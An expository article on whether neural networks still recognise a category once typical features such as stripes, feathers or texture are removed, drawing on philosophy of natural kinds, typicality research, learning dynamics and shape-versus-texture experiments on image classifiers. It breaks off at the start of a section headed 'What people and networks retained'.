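# Whether neural networks still recognise a category when its typical features are removed

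## Typical, essential and relied-upon features

A tiger that has lost its stripes is still a tiger, and most people would go on calling it one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) used this example in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* to show that a feature can belong to the common idea of a thing without determining what the thing is. It is less clear whether an artificial neural network would still recognise the animal as a tiger. Such a network is a program that learns to sort pictures, words or other inputs from examples instead of written rules, and it need not rely on the features people think important. It may have learned to pick out tigers by their build, their stripes, or even the jungle behind them.

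Researchers test whether a network relies on a feature, such as a tiger's stripes, by painting it out of the picture or silencing the part of the network that responds to it, then checking what happens to the category. A category here is a class of things that the network distinguishes, whether or not it has a label for it. A typical feature is one that most members have but a member can lack, as a tiger can lack stripes and a bird can be flightless. An essential feature is one that a thing must have to be a member. A relied-upon feature is one whose removal changes what the network does with the category. It need not be typical or essential, since a network can depend on a spurious feature, such as the water behind a ship, which is not part of the ship. The experiments come from computer vision, work on language models, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.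 The distinction between typical and essential features is older and comes from psychology and philosophy.

### Defining features and family resemblance

In the early 1970s psychologists timed people as they judged whether sentences such as "a robin is a bird" were true. People answered faster when the animal was a typical member of its category. Smith, Shoben and Rips (1974) proposed an explanation in *Structure and process in semantic memory*. They suggested that memory holds a list of features for each noun. Some features are defining, which means every member must have them, as birds must have feathers. Others, such as flight, are only characteristic. A person first compares the two nouns' full lists and answers at once if they match very well or very badly. If the match is middling, the person then compares only the defining features, which takes longer. The first comparison is enough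 to confirm that a robin is a bird, but a penguin needs the second. On this model, removing a typical feature should slow the answer without making it wrong.

Defining features are hard to find. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) chose 20 members from each of six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and had 400 students list the attributes of some of these items, with 90 seconds for each. Four of the categories had a single attribute shared by all 20 members, and the other two had none. Most of the shared attributes were little help in telling members from non-members. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of many other things.

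The lists did overlap. One item shares some attributes with a second, and the second shares others with a third, but few or no attributes are common to all the items. Ludwig Wittgenstein had called this pattern family resemblance. Rosch and Mervis scored each item by how widely the other members shared its attributes, and the score correlated closely with how good an example people had judged the item to be. Among furniture, chairs ranked highest and telephones lowest. Familiarity explains less of this than one might expect. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* notes that a person may see rugs and tables every day and still find tables much more typical of furniture.

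Some members of a category can be more typical than others even if all of them belong to it equally. A robin can be a better example of a bird than an ostrich is, even if both are fully birds. But because typicality is graded, anyone who claims that a category has defining features needs to name some.

### What "essential" can mean

A few words have essential features that are easy to state. A bachelor, for example, is a man who has never married, so a married bachelor is a contradiction. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) guessed that perhaps three hundred words behave like this and tens of thousands do not. His main examples of the second group are natural kinds, classes such as lemons, tigers and acids whose usual characteristics have some common underlying cause. A lemon that never turns yellow is still a lemon. Calling something a lemon suggests that it probably has yellow peel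 and a tart taste, and that if it does, some nature it shares with other lemons accounts for them. Scientists have to discover what that nature is (chromosome structure, for lemons), because knowing the meaning of the word is not enough to identify it.

Saul Kripke reached a similar view in lectures given in January 1970 and printed as *Naming and Necessity*. He argued that if the explorers who first described tigers had been fooled by an optical illusion, and the animals had three legs all along, people would conclude that tigers have three legs, not that there are no tigers. Animals that looked exactly like tigers but turned out on examination to be reptiles, however, would not be tigers. The features people use to pick out a kind are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for belonging to it. Kripke held that having atomic number 79 is what makes something gold. Chemists had to discover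 this, but given that it is true, a yellow metal with a different atomic number is some other substance.

Kripke and Putnam both leave room for choice in what counts as the same kind. In the reconstruction given in the course notes *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011), people introduce the word "water" by pointing to a sample, and the word then covers whatever is of the same kind as the sample, where "kind" might mean a chemical kind, a species or something else. Putnam went further than Kripke, since he took natural kinds to be relative to people's interests. The philosophical paper *Externalism without Essentialism* separates their views on this point. Putnam also allowed that one can give "butterfly" a sense in which an insect without wings is no longer a butterfly, though he thought this sense less important than the usual one.

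Whether ordinary people sort things by essences is a separate, empirical question. The experiments typically describe a creature that changes in appearance but keeps its origin or the way it breeds, as in Frank Keil's story of a raccoon made to resemble a skunk. Lance Rips described a bird that toxic waste had made look like an insect, though it still mated with its own kind and had normal young. Participants rated it more likely to be a bird than an insect. But breeding with a kind does not seem to be enough for people to count a creature as a member. When Pothos and Hahn described a space alien that looked like a crow and bred with crows, most participants denied that it was a crow.

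Pothos, Hahn and Prat-Sala (2010), in *Contingent necessity versus logical necessity in categorisation*, suggest that a non-essential feature might look essential if changing it greatly reduces an item's overall likeness to the category. They taught 100 students an invented category from drawings made of either four parts or eight, then showed them six new drawings with one part changed, the same part in both conditions. Changing one part in four reduces the overall likeness more than changing one in eight, and students who had learned the four-part drawings accepted 1.64 of the six on average, compared with 3.10 for those who had learned the eight-part drawings.

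Pothos and colleagues then tested everyday objects that had lost something central, usually their function, such as a currency that no longer buys anything. Participants said the objects still belonged to the narrow category (are these still coins?) 47% of the time and to the broad one (is this still money?) 38% of the time. If the function defined the object, losing it should have ended membership in both categories alike. The gap is modest, and one of the eleven items, a word processor wrecked by a virus, showed a strong difference in the opposite direction, which the researchers attributed to a misunderstanding. All the objects were man-made, so the result leaves open whether the same holds for natural kinds. Still, it makes it risky to infer that a feature is essential because people's answers changed when it was removed.

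"Essential" is best taken as relative to the definition or theory of the category in use. Being unmarried is essential to bachelors by definition, and atomic number 79 is essential to gold by chemical theory. Feathers are a harder case because the psychologists' lists include them among the defining features of birds, but zoologists class birds by descent and so count a plucked hen as a bird. Furniture may have no useful essential feature.

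### Which features the network relies on

The features that make something a member of a category can be quite different from those a network uses to recognise it. A photograph does not show gold's atomic number or a tiger's chromosomes, so an image network that recognises gold or tigers must use other features, nearly all of them typical ones. It is still unclear how many of these it uses and how well it would recognise the category without any one of them. Conversely, proof that a network depends on stripes would add nothing to our knowledge of tigers.

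Necessity and sufficiency are two measures of a network's reliance on a feature. Necessity is how often the classification changes when a researcher removes the feature. Sufficiency is how often the feature alone produces the classification. In logic, a condition is either necessary or not, and the same is true of sufficiency, but here both are proportions between 0 and 1 that describe the network's behaviour on a particular set of inputs. Removing the same feature can change many classifications when little else is visible but few when much else is visible, as the drawings with four and eight parts show.

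Many experiments instead report accuracy, from which a third quantity, retained accuracy, can be calculated. This is accuracy after removal divided by accuracy on the untouched inputs or network. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a network labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and 720 after the feature is removed. Its retained accuracy is 0.80, but this doesn't determine the feature's necessity. If the network had originally mislabelled 30 of those 720 pictures, then 210 others went from right to wrong. At least 240 labels therefore changed, so the necessity is at least 0.24. Retained accuracy also stays well above zero when a network is only guessing. With ten equally common categories, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so a network that fell to that level from 90% would have a retained accuracy of 0.11. With two categories the figure would be 0.56, which could be mistaken for partial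 recognition.

### Representations, directions and readouts

The discussion so far covers only the labels a network outputs, but its internal processing can also be examined. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. The lists between input and output are the network's internal representations. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, a list of 500 activations specifies a point in a 500-dimensional space, and similar inputs often correspond to nearby points.

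A direction in activation space is a set of weights, one for each activation. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how far a point lies along the direction. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes a common way to find a direction for a chosen concept. To find one for stripes, for example, researchers run pictures that show stripes and random pictures through the network. Each picture's activations in a given layer form a point, and the researchers look for the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of points. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents stripes.

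A readout is whatever uses the representation to decide whether an input belongs to a category. It can be the later part of the network itself or a separate classifier that researchers fit to the activations. When a tiger's stripes are removed, the network's own readout may no longer return "tiger". A new readout fitted to the same layer may still tell stripeless tigers from leopards, in which case the layer still contains the information needed to distinguish them.

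The names researchers give to the features they find may also be inaccurate. Räz discusses a network that learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars and seemed to acquire an airplane detector, though nobody had trained it to label airplanes. But the image region that activates the detector contains much besides an airplane as people understand one, and the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Deleting the detector and calling the result "the network without airplanes" would assume that the detector represents airplanes, which is uncertain.

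### A worked example: hidden feathers and missing feathers

The following classifier and its numbers are invented. It uses three features to decide whether something is a bird, in a world where one thing in ten is a bird. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, because separate pieces of evidence can then be added. The starting value is −2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.1. A feature that is present adds the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in birds to its frequency in other things. A feature that is absent adds the logarithm of the same ratio for its absence. A feature the classifier has no information about adds nothing.

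| Feature | Frequency in birds | Frequency in other things | Added if present | Added if absent | Added if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 0.99 | 0.01 | +4.60 | −4.60 | 0 |
| Flight | 0.80 | 0.10 | +2.08 | −1.50 | 0 |
| Song | 0.50 | 0.05 | +2.30 | −0.64 | 0 |

A robin with all three features scores −2.20 + 4.60 + 2.08 + 2.30 = 6.78, which converts to a probability of about 0.999. Without flight, the probability is 0.96. Without flight or song, which describes something like a silent penguin, it is 0.56, and the classifier only just labels the animal a bird. Neither typical feature is necessary here, but each loss brings the classification closer to changing.

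For an animal that flies and sings, the classifier's probability that it is a bird falls to 0.08 if the input shows that it has no feathers, but is 0.90 if the feathers are merely hidden. This is because showing that a feature is absent supplies evidence against the category, while hiding it only removes evidence in favour. An experimenter who counts label changes would therefore conclude that feathers are necessary for calling this animal a bird in the first case but not in the second, even though the classifier and the animal are the same.

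Sufficiency also depends on whether the other features are hidden or visibly absent. Feathers alone give a probability of 0.92 for "bird" if flight and song are hidden, but 0.56 if they are visibly absent. Rosch and Mervis call the first figure the cue validity of feathers, the proportion of feathered things that are birds. The example also reproduces the effect of sparse descriptions. Hiding the feathers of something that flies and sings doesn't change the label, but if flight is the only other visible feature, hiding the feathers lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.47 and changes the label.

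In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway recall that attributes come in clusters. Things with beaks, for example, also tend to have wings, fly and build nests. A classifier that adds up such features as if they were independent counts some of the evidence more than once and becomes overconfident.

Hiding a feature is also difficult in practice, because a network often has no way to represent "unknown". Suppose the bird classifier receives each feature as a 1 or a 0. Its sum is −8.94, plus 9.19 for feathers, 3.58 for flight and 2.94 for song. A researcher who sets the feathers input to 0, meaning to hide them, has instead described an animal without feathers, and gets an output of 0.08. The input that leaves a feature out of account is 0.5 for feathers, 0.42 for flight and 0.22 for song, so no single number is neutral for all three. The same problem is less obvious in pictures.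 Painting a tiger's flank plain orange shows that the stripes are absent, while laying a grey rectangle over it is meant only to hide them. But the network receives the rectangle as ordinary pixels, with nothing to mark it as a cover. Whether it has the effect of a hidden flank, a grey flank or an object in front of the tiger depends on what the network learned from its training pictures.

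## Why a category comes to depend on one feature or on many

A network learns to recognise birds through training, without being given a definition of "bird". It begins with small random weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. Any reliance on feathers or flight comes from these adjustments. The process is too complicated to solve exactly for most networks, but it has been solved for one very simple kind.

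### The order in which a network learns

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied the deep linear network, which has a layer between input and output but only multiplies and adds. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network learns to output the item's features, such as the ability to fly. A classifier works the other way round, from features to category. But as the deep linear network learns to predict features, it also groups the items into categories that nobody has labelled.

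The following table is an invented set of training data, in which 1 means that the animal has the feature.

| Feature | Robin | Sparrow | Penguin | Trout | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scales | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gills | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition rewrites such a table as a sum of simpler tables, called modes. Each mode has a position, v, for every item, a weight, u, for every feature, and a single strength, s, which measures how much of the original table the mode accounts for. The mode's value in each cell is s × u × v. This table has three modes.

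| | Bird mode | Fish mode | Flight mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength (s) | 2.73 | 2.00 | 0.73 |
| Position of robin and of sparrow | 0.63 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Position of penguin | 0.46 | 0 | −0.89 |
| Position of trout and of salmon | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Weight of feathers and of beak | 0.63 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Weight of flight | 0.46 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Weight of scales and of gills | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Saxe and colleagues proved that a deep linear network that starts from very small weights learns each mode separately. If a₀ is a mode's small initial strength in the network, its strength after time t is

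a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The curve is a sigmoid: it stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. The time this takes is about (τ/s) × ln(s/a₀), so stronger modes come first. With a₀ = 0.001, the network learns the bird mode by 2.9τ, the fish mode by 3.8τ and the flight mode, which separates penguins from the other birds, only by 9.0τ.

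So for a while, the network has learned what birds are like in general but not that penguins are an exception. The bird mode alone gives "penguins can fly" a value of 2.73 × 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.58, and the flight mode later cancels it. In a similar example by Saxe and colleagues, the network temporarily predicts that salmon can fly, which they compare with young children's belief that worms have bones. A network without the middle layer learns all its modes at nearly the same time and never makes such errors.

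### Typicality as a position

Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its position along a category's mode. The robin, at 0.63, is therefore a more typical bird than the penguin, at 0.46. An item's position is the sum of its features' weights divided by the mode's strength. For the robin this is (0.63 + 0.63 + 0.46) / 2.73 = 0.63. The penguin's sum is smaller because it lacks flight.

The same sum gives a robin without flight 73% of its original value, which is the penguin's position, and a robin without feathers 63%. Losing feathers lowers the value more because three birds in the table have feathers and only two can fly. No single loss brings the robin down to zero, the value for the fish.

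Feathers and beaks have the same weight because they occur in the same animals. A psychologist might call feathers defining and beaks merely characteristic, but the network cannot learn this distinction from the training data. If the table also included a platypus, which has a bill but no feathers, the weights could differ, but only because the two features would no longer occur in the same animals. A feature gets a large weight if it is common among members of the category and rare elsewhere, whether or not it is essential.

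Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, define typicality in a similar way for image networks. They average the internal features of a category's typical members to get a prototype. An image's distance from the prototype is the sum of its differences on each feature, each weighted by that feature's relevance to the category. A missing feature increases the distance in proportion to its relevance, but no single feature is required for membership.

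A category does need enough features, however. Saxe and colleagues consider a data set of Nₒ items and N_f features that contains a category of Kₒ items and K_f features. Members have each of the category's features with probability p, and all other combinations of item and feature occur with a lower probability q. How well the network learns the category then depends on a single number, which they call its coherence:

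C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f).

If the coherence C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 features, p is 0.6 and q is 0.2. A category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it even though almost certainly no feature belongs to all 40 members. Rosch and Mervis found this pattern, called family resemblance, in everyday categories. With only 31 features, the coherence drops to 0.98 and the network can't learn the category. The network can therefore learn the category when any one feature is missing, as long as enough others remain.

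Saxe and colleagues list several phenomena that a linear model can't reproduce, including computations that depend on context and the loss of knowledge in damaged networks. Such damage resembles ablation, in which researchers delete part of a network, so the theory is better at explaining how a network comes to rely on particular features than at predicting what an ablation will do.

### Why networks prefer some predictive features

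Most modern networks are nonlinear, and many use the ReLU function, which replaces negative activations with zero. Deep ReLU networks can also learn in steps, as linear networks do. Experiments cited in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) found several plateaus during their training. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives exact solutions for how networks come to represent concepts such as shape and colour as directions. But it finds that ReLU makes learning depend more on the inputs (the pictures, in image classification) and less on the targets (the labels). So a feature's influence may depend on how it appears in the pictures as well as on how well it predicts the label.

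*Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes features by their predictivity and availability, terms it takes from earlier work by Hermann and colleagues. A feature's predictivity is the fraction of examples in which it agrees with the label. Its availability, which is harder to define, is how easily a network can extract and use it. The paper varies availability using parity features, which depend on whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings make the feature less available. For realistic data, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) instead estimates how quickly a particular network would learn the feature.

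Networks can rely on an easily available feature even when a more difficult one predicts the label better. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises earlier experiments that showed this bias. It also cites a theoretical analysis in which the bias is unavoidable in ReLU networks but absent from linear models.

A 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), shows that networks can rely on one feature and ignore another that identifies the category equally well. Each training image consisted of two pictures side by side. In the first class, a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car, and in the second, a handwritten 1 always appeared with a truck. Either picture was enough to identify the class, but the networks based their decisions entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle made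 no difference. Larger networks, ensembles of networks and training on deliberately perturbed images did not change this. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that networks do use the vehicle when one takes the top-ranked components of a spectral analysis as their most important features, so the neglect of the vehicle may not be inevitable.

More data can move a network away from a simple feature if that feature sometimes predicts the wrong label. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) compare training to compressing the labels into the shortest possible message, which consists of a rule for predicting them and a list of corrections for the cases that the rule gets wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of corrections per picture, while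 a complex rule takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1 bits per picture. The complex rule gives the shorter message only if there are more than 2,500 pictures. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from one feature to another in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

On this account, more data would not have led the network to use the vehicle in the experiment with digits and vehicles. The digit always identified the category correctly, so using the vehicle too would have added complexity without correcting any errors. A second feature is most useful to a network when the first one sometimes fails.

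### Simple and complex features in one image network

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, looked for the same preference in a network with ordinary training. They trained a ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then extracted 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer, about five times as many as the layer has units. Each feature is a direction in activation space.

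One study measured a feature's complexity by how early in the network a linear probe could detect it. Simple features, including grass, sky, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks, were detectable from the first layers onwards. Ears, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex features, which were detectable only near the end.

A feature's importance was its average contribution to the score that the network gives a category. Because the network's last step is linear, this is also how much the score would change if only that feature were set to zero. After the first epoch (one pass through the training data), complexity and importance were unrelated. After 90 epochs, simple features tended to be more important. They also tended to appear earlier in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and the time it took to become detectable. The most important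 1% of features grew simpler during training, in that probes could find them in earlier layers.

Because of this trend, the network may rely less on the features that people would put in a definition. Six legs are close to essential to an insect, for example, whereas grass and sky are only its surroundings. But the trend is an average over thousands of features, so it does not establish that the network relies more on grass than on legs for any particular insect. The evidence also comes from a single network. The measure of complexity assumes that every layer makes features as easy to detect linearly as it can, which Fel and colleagues say is clearly false early in training. Their results measure how much features contribute to a category's score, and a category can lose a large contribution and still have the highest score.

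### Losing examples and losing features

A category that depends on many features may also depend on many training examples. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested whether a few training images are responsible for a concept in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, on a tenth of ImageNet. They then fitted probes for two concepts, snakes and the boundary between a finely detailed region and a smooth one, and used an attribution method to estimate how much each training image contributed to the probes' predictions. Finally, they removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images with the highest estimated contributions, retrained the networks from scratch and fitted new probes.

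The new probes detected both concepts as accurately as the old ones, even though the networks had been retrained without the top 10,000 images. Konz and colleagues concluded that the evidence for a concept is spread widely over the training examples. This is plausible, particularly because most images had similar attribution scores to begin with, but the test was lenient. The researchers removed images only from the networks' training data, so every new snake probe still learned from all 2,187 snake photographs in its own data. It could have found a snake direction in a layer shaped mainly by other pictures. The experiment therefore shows that the layer still contained the information needed to recognise snakes, but it does not show that the network's own readout still used it. For the other concept, the accuracy figures come from only 20 test images.

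Even a stricter version of this experiment would not show what happens when a feature is missing. In the table of animals above, deleting the sparrow lowers the strength of the bird mode from 2.73 to 2.14. The network would learn the mode later, but feathers, beaks and flight would all keep substantial weights because they still occur together in the robin. Removing the robin's feathers after training, however, changes the sum the network uses to classify it as a bird. Similarly, if researchers deleted half of the images of digits and vehicles, each remaining image would still contain a digit that identified its class, and a new network would presumably still rely on it. Covering the digit in a test image would remove the only feature the network used.

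Examples that separate a feature from its category change how much a model relies on that feature. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) trained small language models of 68 million parameters on simple stories. They added sentences about two invented categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. One version of the text only repeated the association, another contained only exceptions, and a third described circumstances that strengthen or weaken the association, just as a broken engine makes an airplane less likely to be fast. They then compared the probabilities the models gave to the typical feature in different contexts.

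After training on repetition alone, a strengthening context made the feature more probable than in the plain sentence in only 3% of comparisons, against 62% for the model that had read about such circumstances. Training on exceptions alone mostly destroyed the general association. That model passed the test of whether the plain category name suggested the feature at least as strongly as the name with an irrelevant detail added 17% of the time, against 90% after repetition. A mixture of all the kinds of text gave the best overall result, but its pass rate was only 51%, where chance is 50%. These tests measured whether the model expected the feature, not whether it would still recognise a slow pezzden.

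### Mediation and redundancy

Features can replace one another only if they carry the same information about the category. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes this overlap precisely. It considers several observable parts of the world, X₁ to Xₙ, and a latent Λ, a variable that someone uses to explain the parts but does not observe directly. A category such as "bird" can be a latent, with feathers, flight and song as the parts.

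The latent mediates between the parts if they are independent once its value is known, so that P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) is the product of the separate probabilities P(Xⱼ | Λ). For example, once we know a die's bias, one roll doesn't help us predict the next, so the bias mediates between the rolls. The bird classifier in the previous section added up the evidence from feathers, flight and song, a method that assumes mediation. Wentworth and Lorell allow an error of at most ε, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one that meets the condition exactly. This divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to describe the data using the second distribution instead of the true one.

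The latent is redundant if each part is enough to determine it. Formally, H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every part i, where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, that remains about the latent once part i is known. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the latent is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, the parts are small patches of the bicycle, and any one patch reveals the colour. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is one, since a thermometer in any region gives the same reading, and separate regions are independent once the temperature is known.

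The strict condition is too demanding for most categories, because a single feature seldom settles membership. The blog post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses a weaker condition, which requires only that the latent can be reconstructed when any one part is ignored. Formally, H(Λ | X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every i, where X₋ᵢ is all the parts except i. The die meets the weaker condition but not the strict one, because any 999 of 1,000 rolls give almost the same estimate of its bias, while one roll gives hardly any information about it.

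The weaker condition is also closer to what researchers do when they remove a feature. The invented bird classifier illustrates the difference. Its uncertainty about whether something is a bird is 0.47 bits with no features and 0.03 bits with all three.

| Feature | Uncertainty with only this feature (bits) | Uncertainty with only this feature hidden (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 0.06 | 0.25 |
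| Flight | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Song | 0.37 | 0.04 |

If ε is 0.1 bits, the category fails the strict condition because neither flight nor song is enough alone. It also fails the weaker condition, but only because hiding the feathers restores more than half of the original uncertainty. These figures apply to features that are hidden, not to those that are visibly absent.

The weaker condition guarantees little when there are many parts. In the comments on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, one reader points out that a single atom is not enough to tell whether an animal is a dog. The respondent agrees, but adds that the weaker condition requires too little, because one can drop far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. An intermediate condition might require that most random samples of 2% of the atoms be enough to identify the dog. But one can construct codes in which any 2% of the variables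 reveal a message and any smaller share reveals nothing, so the simplest version of this condition fails. The discussion does not resolve the problem.

Whether a category depends on one feature or many also depends on what is treated as a single part. Covering one patch of a red bicycle doesn't hide its colour, because the other patches are still red, but repainting the bicycle blue removes the red from every patch at once.

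### What redundancy implies for essential features

If a category meets the weaker condition exactly, no single observable part is needed to recognise it, because the others always determine the answer. A network need not use this redundancy, however. With the digits and vehicles, the networks relied on the digit alone, even though each half of the image determines the class. The class therefore satisfies even the strict condition with no error. If the pictures are also paired at random within each class, it satisfies mediation too and is a perfect natural latent.

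Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems which have to cope with unreliable inputs will tend to track natural latents. Shah and colleagues' networks did not have to cope with unreliable inputs, because every training image contained both halves. Redundancy in the data makes it possible for a network to recognise a category when a feature is missing, but whether the network learns to do so depends on training.

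A hidden essence such as ancestry is a mediator in this account. Feathers, beaks and wings occur together largely because birds inherit them from common ancestors. The hidden nature of Putnam's lemons plays the same role. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a latent which mediates between the parts determines any latent that is redundant across them, because whatever two parts have in common must pass through the mediator. So if ancestry fully explains why the features occur together, it also determines whatever category they all redundantly indicate.

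The theorem doesn't work in reverse. Ancestry may include differences that leave no visible sign, and no amount of redundancy among the visible features would reveal them. Kripke imagines reptiles that look exactly like tigers. An image network would have to classify them as tigers, because ancestry can affect its answer only through visible features such as stripes and build. A network that also received DNA sequences might distinguish them from tigers, because ancestry leaves clear signs in DNA.

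## Suppressing shape, texture or colour in images

Most people could recognise a tiger from either its stripes, which are texture, or its build, which is shape. Whether an image classifier could do so depends on what it learned in training. Some researchers test this by combining the shape of one category with the texture of another in a single picture and checking which one the network's label matches. Others weaken one kind of information and count how many pictures the network still labels correctly. Both tests measure the label the network outputs, not its internal representation.

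### A cat with an elephant's skin

Most of these experiments use convolutional networks such as ResNet50, which slide small filters across a picture and combine the results layer by layer. A common view was that such networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) first tested this by converting 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and airplane, to greyscale, black silhouettes and line drawings. Four networks trained on ImageNet did as well as people on the greyscale pictures but much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was wider still for the line drawings. The networks may have needed texture, but they also had not been trained on line drawings, and networks often fail on pictures unlike those in their training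 data.

The researchers therefore designed the cue-conflict test to keep the pictures closer to ordinary photographs. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the 160 objects with 48 textures into 1,280 hybrids, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. For objects with no distinctive surface, such as bottles, they took the texture from photographs of many of the objects side by side. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape's category, divided by the number that match either the shape's or the texture's category. It was 96% for people, 22% for ResNet50, and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks.

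The bias depends on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had been given the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. This network's shape bias was 81%.

### Three objections

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the hybrid images do not isolate texture. Painting the texture of chairs onto a boat also transfers the chairs' colours and pieces of their outlines, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to any of these.

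They also point out that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills the whole picture while the shape appears only once. This favours texture in a network that adds up evidence from every position. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues confined the texture to the object's silhouette and left the background white. Consistent with this objection, the networks' texture bias was weaker, although the researchers considered these pictures harder to interpret.

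The human participants answered by clicking on icons of the 16 categories. The last objection is that these icons showed outlines, which may have steered people towards shape. Geirhos and colleagues had asked another group to ignore shape and report the texture, and these people still showed a substantial shape bias. But the icons could have influenced this group's answers too.

People may also have found the textures hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both categories in each hybrid. The participants identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. With all of ImageNet's labels available, convolutional networks gave the shape's category for an average of 4% of the hybrids and the texture's for 21%. The shape bias of such a network therefore describes a minority of its answers.

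### Preferring a cue and relying on it

Burgert and colleagues mainly argue that the cue-conflict test measures which cue a network prefers, not which one it relies on. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points for the right texture and 2 for the right shape, and outputs the category with the most points. If it sees a cat with an elephant's skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so it answers "elephant". But if researchers smooth away the fur in an image of an ordinary cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and no other category gets any, so the network answers "cat". This network always chooses texture over shape when the two conflict, but it doesn't need texture to answer correctly.

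Shape bias is a ratio of shape to texture recognition, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either. Kim and colleagues note that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They measured the use of each cue separately by showing networks either white outlines on black or a rearranged patchwork of an object's surface. The score is 1 if the network ranks the correct category first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, averaged over the pictures. An ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.56 on outlines, while one trained to resist small alterations designed to fool it scored 0.43. Although the second network was worse at recognising outlines, its shape bias on the cue-conflict test was 74%, against 22% for the ordinary one.

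### Six ways to suppress a feature

Burgert and colleagues' alternative is to suppress one kind of information in an ordinary photograph and measure the network's retained accuracy. They chose two transformations for each kind:

- **Shape.** Patch shuffle cuts the picture into a grid of tiles and rearranges them at random. Patch rotation leaves the tiles in place but turns them.
- **Texture.** A bilateral filter smooths fine detail but largely spares strong edges. Gaussian blur smooths everything.
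- **Colour.** Greyscale conversion removes colour. Channel shuffle swaps the red, green and blue values, which makes the colours wrong instead of missing.

The shape and texture transformations were checked on 800 ImageNet photographs. The texture score measures how much brightness varies within small windows and what share of the image's energy is in fine detail. The shape score compares the image's edges and brightness gradients with those of the original photograph. An unaltered photograph scores 1 on both.

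| Transformation | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Patch shuffle, 6 × 6 tiles | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6 × 6 tiles | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The bilateral filter offered the best compromise among the five smoothing methods tested. But it leaves about half of the texture, whereas shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling even if it relied equally on shape and texture. Shuffling and rotation also create new edges where tiles meet, which adds fine detail. Their perfect texture scores don't reflect this addition because the formulas cap the scores at 1.

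### What people and networks retained

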